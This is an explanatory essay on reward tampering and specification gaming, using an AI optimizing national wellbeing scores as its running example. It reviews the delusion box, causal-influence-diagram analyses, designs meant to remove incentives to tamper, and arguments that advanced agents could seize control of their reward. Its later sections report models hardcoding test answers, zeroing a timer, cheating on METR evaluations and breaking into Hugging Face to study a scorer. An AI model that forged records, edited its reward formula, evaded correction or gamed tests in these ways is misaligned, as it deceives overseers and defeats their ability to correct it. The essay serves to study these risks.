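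In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an employer who decides at random which of two tasks will count for more. A worker who dislikes risk protects himself by working on both. If he doesn't dislike risk enough, the employer does better with some contract that discloses the weights. An optimizer that maximizes its average score doesn't dislike risk at all, so uncertainty alone won't stop it from gaming the score.

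Rotating the questions can still help, for the same reason that using several measures does. Suppose the office counts one of its *n* questions at random, and the optimizer needs a separate trick for each. A real improvement raises all the answers, but a trick raises the score only when its question is counted, which happens one time in *n*. Without a penalty or a budget limit, average corruption in the model falls from 2 points to 2/*n*, or 0.5 with four questions. Openly averaging all four answers would have the same effect, but rotation saves interview time.

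Rotating the questions offers no protection if someone in the office reveals which one will count. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn that details of a secret assessment tend to leak through the decisions it produces, which gives insiders an advantage. Rotation also doesn't protect against a compliment that raises every answer, or against someone who edits the whole file.

Retrospective ratings, in which people rate their lives as they were some years ago, make it harder to raise a score by changing what the numbers mean. But they can make forgery more effective if the office uses them to correct the score. Suppose true satisfaction stays at 7 and an official enters 7.5 for this year. In the next survey, people who remember correctly rate this year at 7. Prati and Senik's method would treat the 0.5 difference as rescaling and add it to the next score. The corrected score would then be 7.5 even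 if nobody forged anything that year, so one forgery would raise the corrected index permanently.

It is safer to use the difference as a warning and have another organization ask the retrospective question. The auditor still has to work out whether people have changed their standards, misremember the past or never gave the recorded answers. An optimizer with influence over the auditor can always offer the most innocent explanation.

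Checks against health and behaviour data make every kind of corruption harder, because a false life satisfaction score doesn't reduce suicides or hospital admissions. They also help when respondents slightly distort their answers. But these data are only loosely correlated with life satisfaction, so they are more likely to expose a false gain of a full point than one of a tenth. The checks can also create new problems. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument that when a child welfare agency counts a family's use of public services as a sign of risk, families may avoid services they need. A ministry that loses money for each hospital admission could similarly discourage sick people from going to hospital. If the ministry also runs the hospitals, it controls some of the data used to check its reports.

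The remaining safeguard is to keep the score out of the reward. Corrupting reports then takes no more effort than before, but the optimizer gains nothing by doing it or by controlling the auditor. Stutzer recommends this safeguard for governments, as he did with Frey, and hopes it will also preserve people's motivation to answer truthfully.

Removing the reward also removes the incentive to improve lives. Many nurses and officials would still try to improve them because they care about the people they serve. An AI system with no goal except its reward would have no other reason to, so its developers would have to reward something else, and the system could try to corrupt that measure instead. A government also can't keep the score entirely out of politics, because voters may reward a minister for good wellbeing figures even if the treasury doesn't.

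## Reward tampering: changing the observation or changing the world

Some machine learning researchers are looking for a way to keep the wellbeing score in an AI system's reward but remove the incentive to tamper with the score. They study reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards.

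### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it to display anything. If a system learns about a country's wellbeing only from a data file, being able to edit that file would give it a delusion box.

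They compared four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to show itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Early observations that its goal is met | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
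| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Not consistently, because its own fakes teach it nothing |

The agent may have only weak evidence that a working box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and let *r* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from honest work if there is one. Ring and Orseau's calculation for the reinforcement learning agent then goes like this:

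1. If the agent tries the box, it gets a reward of 1 whenever the box exists, so it can expect at least *P*.
2. If it works honestly, it can expect at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). This generously assumes that honest work earns the full reward in a world without a box.
3. Using the box is therefore better once *P* is above 1/(2 − *r*).

If an average life satisfaction of 7 out of 10 counts as a reward of 0.7, the agent will use the box by the time *P* reaches 77%. If the average is 9, it may wait until 91%. Raising the average honestly can delay the switch, but prevents it only if the average reaches 10.

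The goal-seeking agent can switch much sooner. In Ring and Orseau's model, success loses half its value with every step the agent takes. If honest success takes 10 steps and a convincing fake takes 3, the agent will use the box once *P* is above 2^(3 − 10), or less than 1%. This is close to the cost-asymmetry argument, except that faking saves only time.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, but it has no reason to make anyone more satisfied. It might learn more from a recession than from a year of steady improvement.

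Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent to a human drug user. Unlike the drug user, the agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it can still reason and follow what is happening around it. A system that had forged its wellbeing score could therefore still notice an approaching auditor.

Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the outside world can change. In a simplified case, the best strategy for a reinforcement learning agent is the same as for an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. Once the agent can give itself the highest reward, it can lose that reward only if somebody interrupts it. A wellbeing system in that position would no longer need nurses or therapists, but it would have a strong incentive to control its auditors. Ring and Orseau give arguments for their claims rather than full proofs, and their analysis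 assumes unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

### Following the arrows

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which designs give an agent an incentive to tamper. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its reward, and circles represent everything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

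For a wellbeing score, the main chain would be:

decision → people's lives → satisfaction → answers → record → score → reward

The optimizer's decision can also affect later steps in this chain directly. The optimizer can change the answers by rewording the questions or bribing respondents, change the record by forging an entry, or change the score by altering the formula. If the optimizer knows who will take part in the survey, a dotted arrow runs from the list of names to its decision, and keeping the sample secret removes that arrow.

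An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. For example, an optimizer may be able to alter a backup of the survey, but it has no incentive to do so if nobody uses the backup to calculate the score. A path shows only that an incentive may exist, because the effect along it could be zero or negative.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its goal is to improve the person's fitness, but it can't observe how active they are and has to rely on the step count from a fitness tracker. Since its goal is fitness, a false step count would only make its advice worse. If its designers rewarded the step count instead, the system could do well by advising the user to strap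 the tracker to a dog. Similarly, life satisfaction reports are useful evidence for an agent that aims to improve lives, but an agent that aims to raise the reports could do so by corrupting them.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a small computer game as their main example. An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The reward at each step is:

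reward = *d* × diamonds in goal area + *r* × rocks in goal area

The intended weights are *d* = 1 and *r* = −1, but the game starts with the wrong weights, so rocks earn reward and diamonds don't. A user stands on one square and corrects the weights if the agent walks past. The agent can also switch the weights itself by stepping on two other squares.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the reward weights for both diamonds and rocks to 1 and collects everything. If one diamond and two rocks end up in the goal area, the agent receives a reward of 3 at every step, but by the intended weights it should receive −1.

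Changing the weights is tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. For a wellbeing score, that rule is the scoring formula. An optimizer could also tamper with it by leaving unemployed adults out of the average. Everitt and colleagues draw a parallel with a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats kept pressing a button for more stimulation, even forgetting to eat and sleep.

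The agent could also keep the faulty weights by walking around the user, which tampers with the feedback that trains the reward function. Everitt and colleagues count this as a form of reward function tampering. The equivalent for a wellbeing score would be to influence the people whose judgements determine what the score rewards. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content, they already tamper with their reward.

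In another version of the game, the agent sees only part of the grid and can add fake diamonds to its view. Everitt and colleagues compare these to little pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent covers its view with fake diamonds, walks to the goal area and collects the reward. It has tampered with the inputs to the reward function, just as forging answers or altering records tampers with the inputs to a wellbeing score.

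| Target of the tampering | In the game | With a wellbeing score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Switching the weights | Changing the scoring formula |
| Feedback that trains it | Walking around the user | Influencing respondents whose ratings teach the system what to reward |
| Inputs | Adding fake diamonds to the view | Altering answers or records |

Influencing respondents can belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how their answers are used. If the city puts residents' answers into a fixed formula, a bribed answer is a false input. If developers use those answers to train a model that will score next year's care, the bribe also corrupts the feedback, so one false answer can affect many later scores.

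Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relation between the observation and the features that matter, beyond the range that the designers intended. Turning a camera is within that range, but putting a picture in front of the lens is tampering. Bribing a resident clearly breaks the relation between her satisfaction and her answer. If staff instead persuade her to be content with less, her answer still matches her satisfaction. Whether they have tampered with the input depends on whether the designers meant to measure her satisfaction or the quality of her life. Theories of wellbeing disagree about which of the two counts as wellbeing.

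An agent can also get an undeserved reward without tampering. An optimizer that sends cheques only to the people in the survey sample gets honest answers but exploits a flaw in the goal itself. Researchers call this specification gaming. People often use the broader term "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define it as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor results on the true goal. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never worsen those results, and show that unhackable proxies are usually impossible.

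The care home's score fails their test, because the manager could raise it by moving money from nurses to bribes.

### An incentive and a price

A causal influence diagram can show that an optimizer could raise its reward by improving lives, coaching respondents or forging records. It doesn't show which plan would be best, because that depends on how much effort each plan takes per point of reward, which the arrows don't represent.

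An optimizer has no incentive to edit the data file if nothing connects the file to its reward, even if editing it would take no effort. Researchers can therefore protect the score by using an auditor to make tampering harder, or by redesigning the agent to remove the connection between the file and the reward. Everitt and colleagues prefer to remove the connection, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences.

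A diagram doesn't protect against tampering if its author has forgotten an arrow. Suppose a ministry draws its diagram on the assumption that only the statistical office can edit the survey file, but the system that allocates the health budget runs on the same server. The diagram would wrongly rule out the easiest form of tampering, which is for the system to edit the file.

### Judging the future by today's rules

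One design removes the incentive to change the reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that agents should judge future outcomes by the reward function they have now. The difference from an ordinary agent is small on paper:

Ordinary agent: sum of *R*(state in year *t*, function in year *t*)

Agent with this design: sum of *R*(state in year *t*, function now)

Suppose a system could raise the official average by 0.08 points, as in an earlier example, by leaving out unemployed people. An ordinary agent would count the increase as a gain. An agent with Schmidhuber's design would judge that future by the average for all adults, which stays the same, so the agent would gain nothing by changing the formula.

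However, the agent might also prevent people from correcting its reward function. If it expects to follow a different function next year, it can expect to stop pursuing what its present function rewards. In the game, an agent that takes this into account doesn't change the weights, but it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If officials noticed that a wellbeing formula left out prisoners, such a system would have an incentive to stop the officials from adding prisoners to the formula.

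Everitt and colleagues describe a version that ignores this effect and plans each action as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions, even though the function may change. In the game, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares that change the weights, and it ends up collecting diamonds. This version makes the reward function easier to correct but protects it less well from accidental changes than the first version does. It seems better for a wellbeing score, since statisticians still disagree about how to calculate one.

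Both versions make assumptions that may not hold for a wellbeing score. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But an official wellbeing formula is public, and local governments may change their spending to suit it. An agent could then have an incentive to change the formula because of how other people would react. Keeping the formula secret would remove this incentive, but citizens could no longer check how their government judges its success.

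The design also doesn't protect the inputs. If the "state" in the formula is just what the data file contains, the agent can falsify future data without changing the current formula.

### What people would have wanted

Another approach treats people's feedback as evidence about the right reward function instead of letting the feedback set the reward directly. Feedback from a person whom the agent has manipulated is poor evidence, so the agent has little reason to produce it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, such an agent has an incentive only to make the feedback more informative. This incentive can still lead to harm, as in one of their examples, where an agent forcefully interrogates people to learn what they want.

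The agent also needs a correct theory of how people's answers relate to their wishes. It never observes the true reward function, so it can't learn that theory from data alone, and designers have to supply part of it. If they assume that people always say what they want, the agent will treat a frightened resident's 9 as sincere.

In a related design, the agent pursues in the real world the reward function that people would have taught it if it had followed a harmless, fixed policy. In the care home, it would judge residents' lives by the standards they would have had if the staff had never told them to expect less, so lowering their actual standards would gain it nothing.

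This design would prevent the agent from creating new adaptive preferences, but it would leave existing ones in place. If a woman had learned to expect very little before the agent arrived, she would still have low standards under the harmless policy.

### Rewarding an estimate of people's lives

Designers could protect the inputs by rewarding only actions they know to be honest. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function with access to everything the agent has observed and done could reward the agent only while it follows an approved plan. A city could pay the care home for hiring nurses and providing therapy, whatever the residents say in the survey. But designers who already know the best plan can instruct the agent to follow it. They want a reward partly so that the agent can discover better ways to help.

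In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the agent's reward on its estimate of the state of the world instead of on its raw observations. In the game, an agent that has taped fake diamonds over its view still has an estimate of where the real ones are. The fakes don't change that estimate, so they don't earn a reward.

This would work well against some forged surveys. In the earlier example with 72 invented answers, a system that can identify which ones it invented would still estimate actual life satisfaction at 7, so its reward would stay at 7. The same is true of a system that put a flattering question at the start of the survey, as long as it has an accurate estimate of how much the question changes the answers.

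The reward function has to interpret the predictive model's estimate correctly. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two predictive models that are both 90% confident of the same fact. One stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If developers swapped one model for the other but kept the old reward function, it would reward the opposite of what they wanted. The agent must also have no incentive to change its predictive model, which requires it to plan as if the model will stay the same.

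The estimate also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an inaccurate model can cause simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Accuracy is especially hard to achieve when the state is somebody's wellbeing, because nobody can observe a person's satisfaction directly. In the game, by contrast, the agent can remove the fake pictures and look at the real diamonds again. Everitt and colleagues explain that training a model to predict its observations encourages it to track progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. Training on surveys strongly encourages a model to track what people will answer. It does less to encourage the model to distinguish a resident who enjoys her days from one whom the staff have coached,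 unless the difference shows up in later data.

A model can sometimes tell a resident who was coached to report high wellbeing from one whose life has improved. The coached resident may give a lower answer after the staff who coached her leave, or she may become ill more often than her answers would suggest. Data on sleep, friendships and hospital visits could also help. But researchers have to decide what such signs mean, and they usually test them against life satisfaction reports. If those reports are wrong in a way nobody has noticed, the model can learn the same error.

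Rewarding an estimate is therefore most useful against forged records, because a forgery replaces a real answer, and least useful against lasting changes to the people who answer. The benefit is still substantial, because forging records probably takes the least effort of any kind of corruption. If the remaining kinds took ten times as much effort, the care home manager in the model would produce a real gain of 0.26 points instead of 0.10.

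Everitt and colleagues show that designers can combine these protections for the reward function and its inputs. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper with either. But they leave open how to choose a good reward function. They also say that researchers still have to turn the designs into practical training methods and test them.

### When the reward itself looks like the goal

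Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a very capable agent, left to infer what its designers care about, might well conclude that they care about scores and not about lives. When people send a large reward because something pleases them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It could be the state of the world or the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute the second hypothesis.

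Suppose a system receives the average life satisfaction score from a survey as its reward. In all its training data, the reward matches the number in the survey file, but the data may also fit the hypothesis that its goal is to make people satisfied. To test whether the reward depends on the file or on people's satisfaction, the system could raise one answer by one point in a file with 1,000 respondents. If its reward rises by 0.001 while nobody's life has changed, the reward depends on the file. The test takes little effort, and the system learns from it that it can increase its reward by falsifying answers.

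The argument needs several assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It plans sensibly under uncertainty, which includes doing experiments when they are worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
4. Experiments that separate the two goals are cheap.
5. It has some way to take control of its reward, and people can't stop it.

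The third assumption is the easiest to question. Designers might bias an agent towards the intended goal, for example by first training it on a large amount of human writing, in which people care more about each other than about survey files. A good written description of the goal might do the same. It is not known whether such a bias would survive years of rewards that depend only on the file. Whether the last assumption holds depends on what the agent can access. A system that only advises a ministry has fewer ways to take control of its reward than one that runs the ministry's computers.

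According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. This goes much further than the claim about tampering. It resembles Ring and Orseau's survival result, since an agent that already receives the highest reward can still use more resources to protect that reward.

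Cohen and colleagues discuss five possible ways to avoid the problem and have serious concerns about all of them. One is myopia, which means making the agent care only about the near future. A myopic agent has little reason to pursue a long plan to seize control of its reward, or to run a programme that takes five years to improve lives. But it could still alter a file of wellbeing reports in an afternoon if it had access.

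Another safeguard is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better plans a person might propose instead of always choosing the best one. Suppose one in 1,000 human plans for raising life satisfaction involves forgery, and the agent picks from the top 10%. Even if every forgery plan is in that group, the agent will choose one only 1% of the time. A stricter cutoff improves the honest plans but also allows more forgery, which could make up 10% of choices if the agent picks from the top 1%.

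The other three approaches are imitating people, avoiding risk, and inferring people's goals from their behaviour. An agent that imitates honest officials has no special reason to tamper, but it may not improve lives any more than they do. Avoiding risk could discourage untested schemes, but an agent that has seen forgery work may consider it less risky than a new health programme. Inferring goals from behaviour avoids reliance on survey answers, but people often act against their own interests, and the agent has to recognise when they do.

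### Do trained systems aim at reward?

These arguments all concern agents that aim at reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce such agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than to complete the task without getting reward.

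He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the robot's internal workings, strengthening its tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Even if the robot later learns that the button exists, it has never been rewarded for trying to press it. A robot that aims at tidy rooms would also have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it could train the robot to care about the button instead of tidiness.

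Turner compares this with evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but did not produce people who care mainly about how many they have. Likewise, training that favours agents with high rewards won't necessarily produce agents that aim at reward. Certain methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries everything often enough. A real agent can't, so it may never try some highly rewarding behaviour, just as a person may never try cocaine.

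Critics reply that reward and the intended task sometimes differ. When they do, a system that picks actions by their expected reward will score higher than one that only tries to do the task, so training should gradually favour it. Turner expects a system to settle on some goal that correlated with reward in the past, such as keeping rooms tidy, before this can happen. Who is right may depend on how often reward and the task differ during training, and on whether the system is already capable enough to notice.

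People also dispute which systems the argument covers. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay concerns "model-free" methods, which strengthen successful behaviour without predicting the results of each action. Some agents instead simulate many plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward, so they aim at reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods.

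Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals. Language models have usually been trained on text about reward long before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers systems that aim at reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them by itself.

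His objection shows that we can't assume a trained system will be the kind of optimizer the argument requires, but not that it would leave wellbeing scores alone. A system could corrupt a survey without caring about the reward signal in its own computer if it had learned to aim for a high survey average. During training, higher averages and better lives might both go along with reward, so either could become its goal. If forged answers ever earned a reward during training, the system would be more likely to learn to aim for the average.

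### What trained systems do

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether small kinds of cheating lead to larger ones. They trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks that the models could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. They then gave the models a chance to change the code that calculated their reward. In about 33,000 trials, the models did so less than 0.2% of the time.

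Turner sees this result as support for his view, since the reward was easy to change and the model almost never changed it. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Even a low rate is a problem if a system gets many opportunities to tamper. At a rate of one in 5,000, a system that faced such a choice every hour would tamper about twice a year, and a single forgery could distort an annual wellbeing score.

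By 2025, language models gaming their programming tasks had become a common problem. When asked to write a program that passed certain tests, the models sometimes wrote the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. One system that had to speed up a program changed the timer to show zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, so changing it is closer to altering a survey answer than to changing the scoring formula.

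Turner regards nearly all such behaviour as specification gaming. The models look for unintended ways to pass the test, but this doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake. The distinction matters less to someone who relies on the test, because a program that passes without working is useless whatever led the model to write it. Likewise, higher scores on a wellbeing survey would be useless if people's lives hadn't improved, whatever led the optimizer to raise them.

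METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

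METR could recognise cheating and recalculate the result because it could see the model's work and a programming task usually has a correct solution. A wellbeing survey doesn't show what the optimizer did to influence the responses, and there is no correct answer to check them against.

AI systems have also acted outside their assigned tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

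None of these systems was optimizing a population's wellbeing. A programming test returns a score within seconds, so a model can try thousands of solutions during training and learn which shortcuts raise its score. A national survey may produce one score a year, which is far too few for a system to learn forgery by trial and error. It would have to plan the forgery in advance or have picked up the habit on other tasks, and nobody has tested whether habits learned in programming carry over to surveys. A company could create conditions much closer to those of programming tests if its app asked millions of users every day how satisfied they were and trained its AI system on their answers.
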